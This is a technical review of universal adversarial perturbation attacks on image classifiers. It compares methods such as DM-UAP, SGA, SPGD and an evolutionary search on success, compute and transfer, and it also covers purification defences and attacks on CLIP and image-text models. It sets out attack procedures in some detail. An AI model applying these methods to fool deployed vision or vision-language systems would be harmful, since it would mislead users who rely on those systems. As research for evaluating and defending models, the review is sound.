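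None of these results separates the benefit of a generator from that of a better loss. Weng and colleagues come closer by using the same losses to train a generator and to optimise a single pattern directly. With the cosine loss on ImageNet photographs, the pattern averaged 96.1% and the generator 95.6%. With cross-entropy, the generator did better, at 99.0% against 94.2%. But their generator takes the photograph as input and can tailor each perturbation, which should make its task easier. A single fixed pattern still did just as well with the cosine loss, which suggests that a strong universal attack does not need a generator.

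### When training a generator pays

None of the three papers gives a training time in seconds, but their settings allow rough counts of the gradients computed. NAG's training levelled off after 60 to 70 epochs on 10,000 images. Each epoch requires gradients for two perturbed copies of each image, so the total is 1.2 to 1.4 million. The UAN trained for 150 epochs on 40,000 ImageNet images, using as many as 6 million gradients. Both counts leave out the generator's computation. SPGD used 50,000 gradients per pattern in Shafahi and colleagues' timing experiment.

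By this measure, NAG becomes as fast as SPGD after roughly 25 patterns, and the UAN after 120. A generator saves no time for an attacker who wants a single pattern. After training, each further pattern takes one forward pass. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds per image for GAP's image-dependent generator on a Titan X graphics card, and universal generators should take similarly little time.

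The advantage was much larger in 2017. At the speed Mopuri and Garg measured on GoogLeNet, the iterative DeepFool method would have taken 16 days to produce 100 patterns. Cos-UAP takes about a minute per pattern, so it would now produce 100 in less than two hours.

Defenders are the most likely to want many patterns. Chaubey and colleagues describe the Perturbation Rectifying Network, which tries to remove a universal perturbation from an image before the classifier processes it. Training it requires many varied patterns, and the original algorithm generated them so slowly that the network's developers made synthetic ones from a smaller set of existing patterns.

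Generated patterns are less useful for retraining the classifier, because the generator goes out of date when the classifier's weights change. Hayes and Danezis alternated 20 times between training a UAN against VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and retraining the classifier on the UAN's patterns. Each retrained classifier correctly classified nearly all images with the old patterns, but a new UAN fooled it again. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds, and had levelled off by the end.

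Generators also need many training images. On ResNet-152, NAG's fooling ratio rose from 61.5% with 1,000 images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. The UAN needed fewer on CIFAR-10. Its success rate hardly improved beyond 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, but was only 17.1% with 50 images.

### Searching without gradients

Evolutionary search needs only the classifier's outputs, while generators and direct gradient methods need access to its weights. It keeps a population of candidate patterns, scores each one by running the classifier, and combines and alters the better ones. The search is difficult because each score is a single number, whereas one gradient gives a direction for all 150,528 values of the pattern.

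*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a population of 50 candidates. Each candidate is an array with one decimal number for every pixel value (a float-coded representation), whereas an earlier evolutionary attack by Gupta and colleagues used whole numbers. At the start, most entries are zero and the rest are random numbers between −σₖ and σₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of pixel value k over the training images.

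The fitness of a candidate v is

Γ(v) − λ·max(0, ‖v‖ − ε),

where Γ is its misclassification rate on the current images, λ here sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is the size above which the penalty applies. A candidate that is slightly too large loses a little fitness but can still win, whereas the earlier attack gave no reward to candidates outside its bounds. The threshold falls exponentially from 85 to 35 over 64 generations, so it is about 55 halfway through. Each generation then works as follows.

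1. Choose small random groups of candidates and make the fittest in each group a parent.
2. Create offspring by taking each entry from either parent with equal probability.
3. Select some offspring for mutation and replace 0.5% of their entries, about 750 values, with new random numbers.
4. Set some random entries to zero, unless the population has already met the size limit.

Crossover and mutation become less frequent as the search goes on. Wang and colleagues do not carry the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, as many evolutionary algorithms do. When they tried this, a large pattern from the first generation remained the best candidate for the whole run, because its smaller offspring never scored higher.

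The search scores each candidate on a batch of 64 images and changes the batch every four generations. A run of 64 generations therefore uses 16 batches, or at most 1,024 different images. With 50 candidates per generation, it makes 204,800 classifier queries. Each query is only a forward pass, so the total computation is probably similar to that of SPGD's 50,000 gradients, which need forward and backward passes.

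The finished pattern, computed on GoogLeNet alone, lowered the accuracy of three networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 81.1% | 58.2% |

The earlier evolutionary attack lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared change of 394 per pixel value. The new pattern is stronger and much fainter, with a mean squared change below 50.

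Much of the search's progress seems to be in making the pattern fainter. In the run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation, which was random noise, to 54.7% in the last, a difference of two images in a batch of 64. Over the same run, the pattern's norm fell from about 110 to 40. Testing random noise with the same norm as the final pattern would show how much of that pattern's effect comes from evolution.

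These results cannot be ranked against those of gradient methods because the perturbations are limited differently. The evolutionary attack uses a soft penalty on the overall norm instead of the usual cap of 10 on every pixel change. A typical σₖ is about 58 on the 0 to 255 scale, so single values can change by nearly six times the usual limit. But a pattern that changes every value by 10 has a mean squared change of 100, twice the evolutionary pattern's maximum, so neither limit is stricter in every respect.

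Wang and colleagues also report accuracy instead of the fooling ratio, and do not specify how many images their final test used. For comparison, SPGD lowered the same architecture's accuracy to 19.8% under the usual cap. An attacker who lacks access to the target's weights could also compute a pattern on a surrogate network, which requires no queries to the target. For example, NAG's patterns for VGG-19 fooled GoogLeNet on 74.5% of images.

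## Success rates and computing cost compared

Researchers have tested most of the algorithms that use photographs on the same five ImageNet networks with an l-infinity budget of 10, so one table can compare their white-box fooling ratios, in percent. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, the 2025 paper that introduced DM-UAP, is the source of every row but the last. Six of those rows repeat results from the methods' own papers, and only the SGA and DM-UAP rows come from the 2025 paper's own runs. The last row comes from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, the 2023 paper that introduced SGA.

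| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average | Origin of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DeepFool method | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 | Copied |
| NAG | 96.4 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 87.1 | Copied |
| GAP | – | 82.7 | 83.7 | 80.1 | – | 82.2 | Copied |
| DF-UAP | 96.2 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 | Copied |
| Cos-UAP | 96.5 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 94.2 | Copied |
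| AT-UAP | 97.0 | 90.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 94.9 | Copied |
| SGA | 97.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 95.0 | Re-run in 2025 |
| DM-UAP | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 95.9 | Own paper |
| SGA with momentum | 97.4 | 92.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 95.9 | Own paper |

Some of the copied figures are in the wrong column. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured their 93.3% on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and NAG's 96.4% is also a CaffeNet result. GAP's 82.7% appears to come from Inception-v3 instead of GoogLeNet. GAP's average covers only three networks.

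DF-UAP, from 2020, averages 10.4 points above the original algorithm, and the best later methods add only another 3.0. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, since AT-UAP's result on ResNet-152 had a standard deviation of 0.78 over five runs.

DM-UAP's lead over SGA also depends on the version of SGA. The 2025 comparison used SGA without momentum. The published results for SGA with momentum have the same average as DM-UAP, with a higher ratio on ResNet-152 and a lower one on GoogLeNet. The re-run row also probably includes a number copied from the SGA paper. The DM-UAP paper's white-box table lists 90.64% for SGA on GoogLeNet, which is identical to a number in the SGA paper, but its transfer table lists 88.46%.

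### Re-running the original algorithm

Both teams also ran the iterative DeepFool method themselves, using 10,000 training images and the usual budget. Their white-box results (in percent) differ from the published ones and from each other.

| Network | Published in 2017 | Re-run in 2023 | Re-run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CaffeNet in 2017) | 93.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 74.5 | 55.0 |
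| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| **Average** | 82.5 | 79.0 | 69.4 |

How much progress the field seems to have made depends on whether the original algorithm's published results or those from the 2025 re-run are used as the baseline. On GoogLeNet, DM-UAP is 14 points above the published figure and 38 points above the re-run. Averaged over the five networks, its lead is 13.5 points over the published figures and 26.6 points over the re-run.

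Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the teams used different copies of the networks. In 2017, the pattern computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, but the two re-runs got only 29.4% and 31.3%. Because the re-runs' results are close, both teams' ResNet-152 probably had different trained weights from the 2017 network or received images in a different form.

That can't explain why the two re-runs disagree by 22 points on ResNet-152 itself. SPGD fooled this network on 90.8% of images in 2023 and 90.3% in 2025, so the teams' copies seem to behave alike. The gap more likely comes from how each team ran the DeepFool loop. The result depends on the target ratio, the maximum number of passes through the images, and the maximum number of DeepFool rounds per image. Neither paper's main text gives these settings for the original algorithm.

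The evidence is consistent with the algorithm having been stopped too early in the 2025 tests on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. When Dai and Shu ran it until its fooling ratio stopped rising, it reached 87.0% on GoogLeNet, higher than the published figure. These two networks are also the deepest of the five and may need more passes than the others. Their 2025 figures therefore reflect one implementation and may understate what the algorithm can do.

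Newer methods have proved easier to reproduce. The 2025 re-run of AT-UAP averaged 94.7%, compared with a published 94.9%. GAP fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images, compared with a published 83.7%. The published figures for these methods are fairly safe to use in a comparison, but figures for the original algorithm should be given with their source.

### Transfer

The methods differ more in transfer than in white-box tests. The next table uses only the 2025 runs, so every method was tested on the same copies of the networks. Each transfer figure is an average over 20 pairs, because the pattern from each of the five networks was tested on the other four. All figures are in percent.

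| Method | White-box, 10,000 images | Transfer, 10,000 images | White-box, 500 images | Transfer, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DeepFool method | 69.4 | 39.8 | 27.1 | 19.8 |
| GAP | 81.9 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 36.3 |
| SPGD | 91.7 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 32.2 |
| AT-UAP | 94.7 | 57.7 | 86.6 | 48.7 |
| SGA | 94.5 | 61.2 | 77.9 | 47.8 |
| DM-UAP | 95.9 | 64.3 | 92.3 | 59.4 |

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP transferred better than SGA in 19 of the 20 pairs, by 3.1 points on average. The exception was the pattern from GoogLeNet tested on AlexNet. In the 2023 tests, however, SGA with momentum averaged 63.9%, almost the same as DM-UAP in the 2025 runs. Plain SGA scored about a point lower in 2025 than in 2023, so a direct comparison might show a small lead for DM-UAP.

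The choice of surrogate affects transfer more than the choice between these two methods. DM-UAP's patterns from GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on an average of 69.1% of images, compared with 56.0% for its patterns from AlexNet. The ranking of surrogates has changed since 2017, when the VGG patterns transferred best and the GoogLeNet pattern worst.

Both teams also computed patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and tested them on those two networks and four others. In the 2025 runs, DM-UAP's average fooling rate was 76.9% and SGA's was 74.2%. But SGA averaged 76.3% in 2023, or 77.1% with momentum, so DM-UAP's lead again depends on the 2025 re-run of SGA. The 2025 runs evidently went less well, since SPGD's joint pattern fooled AlexNet, one of its surrogates, on 71.0% of images, compared with 93.8% in 2023.

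### Results with 500 training images

The methods' success rates differ more with 500 images. Averaged over all 25 combinations of surrogate and tested network, DM-UAP reached 66.0%, AT-UAP 56.3% and SGA 53.9%. The 12-point gain that the paper reports over the previous best method is DM-UAP's lead over SGA. Its lead over AT-UAP, its strongest competitor in this setting, is 9.7 points.

Much of DM-UAP's lead over SGA comes from ResNet-152. Perturbations computed on that model had an average success rate of 69.6% with DM-UAP and 43.2% with SGA. Across the other four surrogates, DM-UAP leads by an average of about 8.5 points.

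DM-UAP also needs more computation per image. In each pass, it takes ten steps on the weights, ten on the images and one on the pattern, so it computes 21 gradients per image, while SPGD computes one. Over 20 passes through 500 images, DM-UAP computes 210,000 gradients and SPGD computes 10,000. Giving SPGD more passes over the same images might narrow the gap in success rate.

The same table contains a fairer comparison. SPGD with 10,000 images computes 200,000 gradients, almost as many as DM-UAP with 500 images. DM-UAP did slightly better with one twentieth of the images, reaching 92.3% against 91.7% in the white-box test and 59.4% against 56.1% in transfer. This is better evidence of DM-UAP's data efficiency than the 12-point lead.

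The original algorithm needs many more images than its first results suggested. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images with a perturbation computed from 500 images. Two re-runs with 500 images reached 16.6% and 15.9%, not far above the rate for random noise. The re-runs agree closely here, but not when they use 10,000 images.

### Time and memory

The DM-UAP paper compares the time and memory each method needed to compute a pattern on VGG-16 with the method's average fooling ratio over all five networks. VGG-16 is one of the five, so the other four results in that average measure how well the pattern transfers to networks it was not computed on. The table lists the VGG-16 and transfer results separately.

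| Method | Minutes | Memory, MiB | White-box, VGG-16 | Transfer, other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 28.0 | 19,620 | 92.8% | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| AT-UAP | 72.6 | 20,210 | 96.7% | 52.3% | 61.2% |
| SGA | 88.7 | 10,382 | 97.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| DM-UAP | 141.4 | 20,714 | 98.4% | 62.7% | 69.8% |

Dividing the extra minutes by the extra percentage points gives a price for each improvement.

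| Change of method | Extra minutes | Minutes per point, average of all five | Minutes per point, white-box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD to AT-UAP | 44.6 | 165 | 12 |
| SPGD to SGA | 60.8 | 10 | 12 |
| SPGD to DM-UAP | 113.5 | 13 | 20 |
| SGA to DM-UAP | 52.7 | 19 | 88 |

AT-UAP looks inefficient by the overall average because its pattern for VGG-16 transferred slightly worse than SPGD's, but as a white-box attack it gains about as much per minute of computing as SGA. It did much better with GoogLeNet as the surrogate, where its patterns averaged 71.2% over the five networks, compared with 62.8% for SPGD and 70.9% for SGA. The efficiency figures in the table therefore apply to VGG-16 and could be quite different for other surrogates.

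Switching from SGA to DM-UAP adds almost an hour of computing time and raises the white-box success rate by 0.6 points. The transfer success rate rises more, by about one point for every 16 extra minutes.

Momentum adds less computation than any of these changes. In the 2023 tests, adding it to SPGD raised the average success rate for VGG-16 patterns by 3.1 points without computing any more gradients. Adding it to SGA raised the average by 1.1 points, which would close about 40% of the 2.7-point gap between SGA and DM-UAP.

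The measured times also understate how much more computing the slower methods do. If every method made 20 passes over 10,000 images, as the paper's settings suggest, SPGD computed 200,000 gradients at 8.4 milliseconds each, while AT-UAP computed 2.2 million and DM-UAP 4.2 million, both at about 2.0 milliseconds each. A gradient should take about the same time in all three methods, because they send similar batches through the same network. Most of SPGD's 28 minutes must therefore have gone into something else, perhaps loading images from disk. With faster loading, SPGD could finish in well under ten minutes, and DM-UAP would take closer to 20 times as long as SPGD, rather than the measured five.

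SGA uses about half the memory of the others because it computes gradients on ten images at a time. It would fit on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes, while the others need more than 20 at these batch sizes. They could also save memory with smaller batches, but they would run somewhat slower.

DM-UAP needs 1,094 MiB more memory than SPGD, and the shifted weights and their gradient should take up about 1,056 MiB of that. The extra memory is small for VGG-16 but grows with the size of the network. For large models, the DM-UAP paper suggests shifting only some of the weights.

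### Whether a one-off cost matters

The DM-UAP researchers acknowledge the extra time but consider it negligible because an attacker spends it only once. They are right for a single attack. Spread over the 50,000 validation images, 141 minutes is 0.17 seconds per image, and over a million images it would be less than 0.01 seconds per image.

The argument is weaker if the attacker first has to choose settings. The best value for each of DM-UAP's two radii depended on whether the other shift was switched on. The researchers tried seven values for each radius, mostly with 500 images to keep the runs short. Trying all 49 combinations with 10,000 images would take almost five days at the measured speed.

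A defender who needs new patterns as the classifier changes has to repeat the computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ten new patterns for each round of retraining VGG-F. For a network like VGG-16, ten patterns would take 4.7 hours with SPGD, 14.8 with SGA and 23.6 with DM-UAP, and every further round would take as long again.

Universal adversarial training updates the pattern at every batch. The alternating version needs two gradients per image, and replacing the one for the pattern with a full DM-UAP update would bring the total to 22, so training would take about eleven times as much computation. Stronger patterns might produce a more robust classifier, but the DM-UAP paper does not test this.

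### Patterns computed on vision transformers

In a vision transformer, each image patch can draw information from all the others, whereas the five standard networks build their output from small local filters. The DM-UAP researchers computed patterns on four transformers and tested them on those five networks. The table gives the average fooling ratios in percent.

| Surrogate | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
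|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.5 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| ViT-L | 30.1 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| DeiT-S | 30.9 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| DeiT-B | 32.8 | 35.9 | 36.6 | 39.5 |

DM-UAP did best on every surrogate, averaging 49.3% compared with 33.6% for SPGD. But even its patterns transferred less well than those computed on convolutional networks, which averaged 64.3%. AT-UAP beat SGA on all four transformers, although it had transferred less well than SGA between convolutional networks.

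DM-UAP's patterns from DeiT-S did 13.6 points better than those from the larger DeiT-B, so a larger surrogate is not necessarily better. These results all concern transfer to other models and do not show how easily the patterns fool the transformers used to make them.

### Images cleaned before classification

The DM-UAP researchers tested three defenses that try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail. NRP, a purifier network, restores an image so that its features resemble those of a clean one. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network. The fooling ratios are percentages, averaged over the five networks.

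| Cleaning method | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| JPEG | 67.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| NRP | 49.4 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| DiffPure | 37.8 | 37.8 | 39.7 |

JPEG compression widened the gap between SPGD and the newer methods, probably because SPGD's patterns depend more on fine detail. The effect of compression varied greatly between networks. After compression, DM-UAP's patterns still changed 93.0% of AlexNet's labels but only 53.7% of ResNet-152's, where SGA's patterns changed slightly more (56.6%).

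The differences between attacks almost disappear under NRP and DiffPure. An attacker who expects such a defence gains little from the extra hour or two that DM-UAP takes.

The remaining ratios of 38% to 51% may also overstate the attacks' success, because cleaning itself alters the photograph and can change its label. With DiffPure, every attack scored between 36% and 41% on every network, although the networks differ widely in how easy they are to fool. That looks more like a constant effect of the cleaning than an effect of the perturbations. Cleaning unperturbed images and counting the changed labels would show whether it is.

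However, the patterns were not designed to withstand the cleaning. An attacker who knows the defence could include it when computing the gradients and might do better.

### Newer classifiers and image-text models

Results on the five standard networks are a poor indication of how vulnerable current models are, and recent papers have only slightly broadened the range of networks tested. In 2025, Lee and colleagues added DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which are all convolutional networks from 2019 or earlier.

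How a network learns also matters, and all five standard networks learned from labelled images. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared a supervised ResNet-50 with seven versions that had learned their image features without labels. Under universal attacks, the supervised network lost 50% of its original accuracy, and the most resistant version, MoCoV3, lost 38%. The architecture is the same, so the training method must account for the difference. An early version of the same method, MoCoV1, lost 77%, so learning without labels does not protect a network by itself. These relative losses of accuracy can't be converted into fooling ratios.

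CLIP models, which classify a photograph by finding the category description that matches it best, differ more from the standard set. *X-Transfer Attacks* tested universal perturbations with a budget of 12 on nine CLIP image encoders that the attacker had not used as surrogates. Success here is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The table compares some of the methods, including C-PGC, an earlier attack designed for CLIP.

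| Method | Surrogate | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | Image classifier | 24.3% | 40.7% |
| TRM-UAP | GoogLeNet | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| C-PGC | One CLIP encoder | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| X-Transfer's loss alone | One CLIP encoder | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| X-Transfer | Choice of 16 CLIP encoders | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| X-Transfer | Choice of 64 CLIP encoders | 63.4% | 75.6% |

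Patterns from GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, still noticeably affect CLIP, but a varied collection of surrogates helps far more than any refinement of the method. Choosing encoders at random from the set of 16 gave an average loss of 66.9%, and the rule that favours resistant encoders added only 2.3 points.

Transfer also depends on the type of surrogate. Patterns computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly against transformer encoders, but those computed on transformers transferred to convolutional ones. Transfer among five convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence of transfer to the transformers that many newer systems use.

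This attack also needs much more computing time. With the set of 16 encoders, it took 2.3 GPU days when each update used four of them. That is more than 20 times as long as DM-UAP took on VGG-16, though the two ran on different hardware. Using one encoder per update took 0.3 GPU days and worked almost as well as using all 16, which took 8.0 GPU days.

The patterns also affected models that describe images or answer questions about them. When the attack could choose from 64 encoders, the standard captioning score on one dataset fell by 64.1% for BLIP2 but only 29.6% for LLaVA-7B. Both are small open models from 2023, so the results may not hold for today's commercial systems.

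Budgets vary across attacks on other kinds of models. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacks SAM2, which outlines objects in images and videos. A budget of only 4 reduced the overlap between predicted and true outlines by an average of 33%, so newer models are not necessarily harder to attack. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) uses a budget of 20 against models that analyse tissue images. Computing a pattern from 900 images took about 13 minutes on an RTX 4090. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images at once and finds that success rises strongly with the budget, so results at 16 or 20 should not be ranked alongside results at 10.

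What counts as success is also less clear for models that produce text. *VisInject* (2026), which tests universal perturbations on four open image-text models at a budget of 16, criticises reported success rates of 60% to 80% for mixing perturbations that merely disrupt an answer with those that make the model produce content the attacker chose. The latter can be much more useful to an attacker.

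## How smooth the perturbation patterns are

A budget of 10 limits how far each pixel value can move, but not how much neighbouring values can differ. Within the same budget, one pattern can look like television static and another like a gradual change in shade. Smoothness could affect how visible a pattern is and how well it transfers, but researchers have mostly judged smoothness from enlarged pictures.

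### Total variation and high-frequency energy

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent entries. If v(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, then

TV(v) = Σ |v(i, j+1) − v(i, j)| + Σ |v(i+1, j) − v(i, j)|.

A 4-by-4 pattern has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbours. On a checkerboard of +10 and −10, all 24 pairs differ by 20. If the left half is +10 and the right half −10, only the four pairs across the middle differ.

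| | Checkerboard | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (l-infinity norm) | 10 | 10 |
| Euclidean length (l2 norm) | 40 | 40 |
| Neighbouring pairs that differ | 24 | 4 |
| Total variation | 480 | 80 |

Neither norm distinguishes the two patterns, so neither kind of budget forces a pattern to be smooth.

Dividing the total variation by the number of pairs of neighbouring pixels gives the average difference between neighbours, which can be compared across image sizes. These are the values for some simple patterns of 224 by 224 pixels within a budget of 10.

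| Pattern | Average difference between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 20 |
| +10 or −10 at random | about 10 |
| Random values between −10 and 10 | about 6.7 |
| Two halves | 0.04 |
| The same value everywhere | 0 |

The checkerboard looks more orderly than random noise but is at least twice as rough. A pattern with clear geometric structure is therefore not necessarily smooth.

High-frequency energy is another measure. A Fourier transform writes the pattern as a sum of waves, and each wave's energy is its squared strength. High-frequency waves repeat every few pixels, and low-frequency waves are broader. The 4-by-4 checkerboard has all its energy at the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. The pattern of two halves consists entirely of waves that complete one cycle across the grid, which is the lowest frequency apart from a constant shade.

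Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, compute this energy by blurring the pattern r with a filter h and measuring what the blur removes:

Ω(r) = ‖r − r∗h‖²,

where r∗h is the blurred pattern. A fainter pattern has a lower Ω even if its texture is the same, so they also divide by ‖r‖² to get the share of energy in fine detail. With a blur one pixel wide, this share was 87% for DeepFool's single-image perturbations on VGG-16, 85% on ResNet-152 and 66% on Inception-V3.

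Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, use the entropy of the Fourier transform, −Σ P log P, where P is the probability of each entry. Entropy is high when the energy spreads over many frequencies. Photographs concentrate their energy at low frequencies, so a wider spread usually means more fine detail. But the measure fails for regular patterns. The 4-by-4 checkerboard has one non-zero Fourier entry and the pattern of two halves has two, so the checkerboard gets the lower entropy although it is much rougher.

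### The effect of the network

The iterative DeepFool method produces different textures on different networks. Chaubey and colleagues describe its patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 as coarse and those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 as much finer. Since the algorithm is the same, the network must account for most of this difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that five patterns for GoogLeNet looked alike even though they were nearly perpendicular as vectors, which supports this explanation.

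Chaubey and colleagues associate the coarse patterns with shallower networks. Four networks are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in design.

The coarseness does not seem to come from the individual DeepFool steps. By the measure of Dabouei and colleagues, steps on VGG-16 contain slightly more fine detail than steps on ResNet-152. If the universal pattern for VGG-16 really is smoother, the fine details probably cancel when the algorithm adds up the steps, while the broader parts accumulate. Measuring the energy of the finished patterns would test this explanation.

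Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the texture also depends on which layer of the network the singular vectors are computed for. Several of the textures resembled published pictures of what most strongly activates an early, edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. The researchers suggest that such patterns disrupt a network's edge detection by covering the photograph with new edges.

Hardening a network also changes the texture. Shafahi and colleagues computed patterns for three versions of AlexNet. The pattern had clear geometric structure for the ordinary network, less for the network given low-compute universal training, and little for the fully hardened network. Among their hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the less robust ones also produced more geometric textures.

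A pattern may have little structure because the attack failed. If no direction works on many images, successive gradients point in different directions and the result resembles noise. But hardened networks do not always produce faint or shapeless patterns. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, the study that introduced shared adversarial training found much more perceptible patterns on its hardened networks than on ordinary ones.

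### The effect of the algorithm

Shafahi and colleagues compared optimisers on one network using CIFAR-10. After 160 updates, plain SGD had produced a noisy pattern, while sign steps and Adam had produced geometric shapes and checkerboards.

The sign operation is a plausible explanation. Suppose the gradient along a row of four pixels is (0.02, −0.01, 0.02, −0.01). Plain SGD barely changes the pattern, while a sign step changes it by (1, −1, 1, −1). Eight such steps produce a full-strength checkerboard. The sign operation also turns a gradual slope such as (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, −0.8) into (1, 1, −1, −1), which has an abrupt edge in the middle. Adam also enlarges small gradients, though less uniformly.

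Plain SGD also produced by far the weakest pattern, which may look noisy only because 160 updates were too few. The stronger patterns are not necessarily smoother, since a checkerboard has the highest total variation the budget allows.

In the singular vector method, changing the objective affects the pattern's texture even when the network and layer stay the same. The parameter q determines how much weight the largest disturbances in the layer receive. As Khrulkov and Oseledets raised q from 1 to 5 on VGG-19, the edges in the pattern became clearer and the fooling ratio rose, peaking at about q = 5.

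Clearer edges could make these patterns either smoother or rougher. The method normally sets every entry to +10 or −10, so the total variation is 20 times the number of neighbouring pairs with opposite signs. This total is low when sharp edges separate large uniform areas and high when the pattern has many thin lines. Khrulkov and Oseledets show pictures of the patterns but do not count the opposite-sign pairs.

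None of these studies measures the total variation or high-frequency energy of patterns from both the iterative DeepFool method and a newer algorithm on the same network. Any claim that newer algorithms produce smoother patterns therefore rests on visual inspection. The JPEG results suggest only indirectly that SGA's and DM-UAP's patterns depend less on fine detail than SPGD's.

A direct comparison would take little compute. Researchers could compute several patterns with each algorithm on the same copy of VGG-16, using the same images and perturbation budget, and report the average difference between neighbouring entries and the share of high-frequency energy. They should also report how many entries have reached the limit, because a pattern well inside the budget has a lower total variation for that reason alone.

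### Patterns without low frequencies

An attacker can also control the texture directly. Zhang and colleagues compute a high-pass pattern by adding a filter F to a mini-batch gradient method. The filter takes the Fourier transform of the pattern v, sets every entry in a central square of low frequencies to zero, and transforms the result back. The algorithm adds F(v) to each image instead of v, so the gradient improves only the part of the pattern that passes the filter.

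They trained on ImageNet with a budget of 10. The table gives the white-box fooling ratios in percent.

| Pattern | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 94.4 | 86.0 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| High-pass | 91.1 | 84.4 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 78.4 | 87.3 |

Removing the low frequencies lowered the average by only 3.5 points and made almost no difference on VGG-16. ResNet-152 was the exception, with a loss of 8.3 points.

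The published pseudocode clips v before filtering it, so the pattern added to the image can exceed the budget. For example, with a budget of 10, a filter that only subtracts the average turns (10, 10, 10, −10) into (5, 5, 5, −15). The two rows of the table are comparable only if the implementation clips again after filtering.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of fine patterns to the networks' sensitivity to high frequencies. They extracted one band of frequencies from an image, scaled it to a chosen strength, added it to a photograph and tested whether the band or the photograph dominated the network's output. Stronger bands and higher-frequency bands had more influence, and frequency mattered at least as much as strength.

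The universal version of SmoothFool is evidence against some researchers' conclusion that universal perturbations that fool a network on most images are "strictly" a high-frequency phenomenon.

### SmoothFool

Dabouei and colleagues keep DeepFool's iterative loop but replace each step with a smooth one. For an image x, the single-image part works as follows.

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point x_p across the decision boundary.
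2. Compute the gradient difference w at x_p, which is perpendicular to the boundary there.
3. Blur w with a Gaussian filter of width σ to get a smooth direction w̃.
4. Move along w̃ until the image reaches the boundary's flat approximation: r = [w·(x_p − x) / (w·w̃)]·w̃.
5. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, with w = (6, −2, 6, 2) and w·(x_p − x) = 40. The shortest step to the boundary is (3, −1, 3, 1), which has length 4.5. Smoothing replaces each entry of w with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, treating the two ends as neighbours, which gives w̃ = (3, 2, 3, 4). Since w·w̃ is also 40, the smooth step equals w̃ and has length 6.2. The differences between adjacent pixels in the step add up to 3 instead of 10, but the step is 38% longer.

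The increase is larger on real networks because most of a gradient's energy is in fine detail that the blur removes. On VGG-16, with a blur width of 2, the single-image perturbations were 2.3 times as long as DeepFool's. Fine detail made up 5% of their energy, compared with 87% for DeepFool's.

The universal version must also keep the sum of the steps within the size limit. Dabouei and colleagues avoid ordinary clipping because it treats each pixel separately. Their SmoothClip method marks the entries that exceed the limit, blurs the resulting map and subtracts a multiple of it from the pattern. The blur makes the neighbours of an excessive value shrink along with it. SmoothClip repeats the process until every entry is within the limit.

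Clipping a perturbation to the same limit at every pixel cannot increase its total variation, because it never widens the difference between neighbouring pixels. It can still create sharp corners where a slope meets the limit, and these add high-frequency energy.

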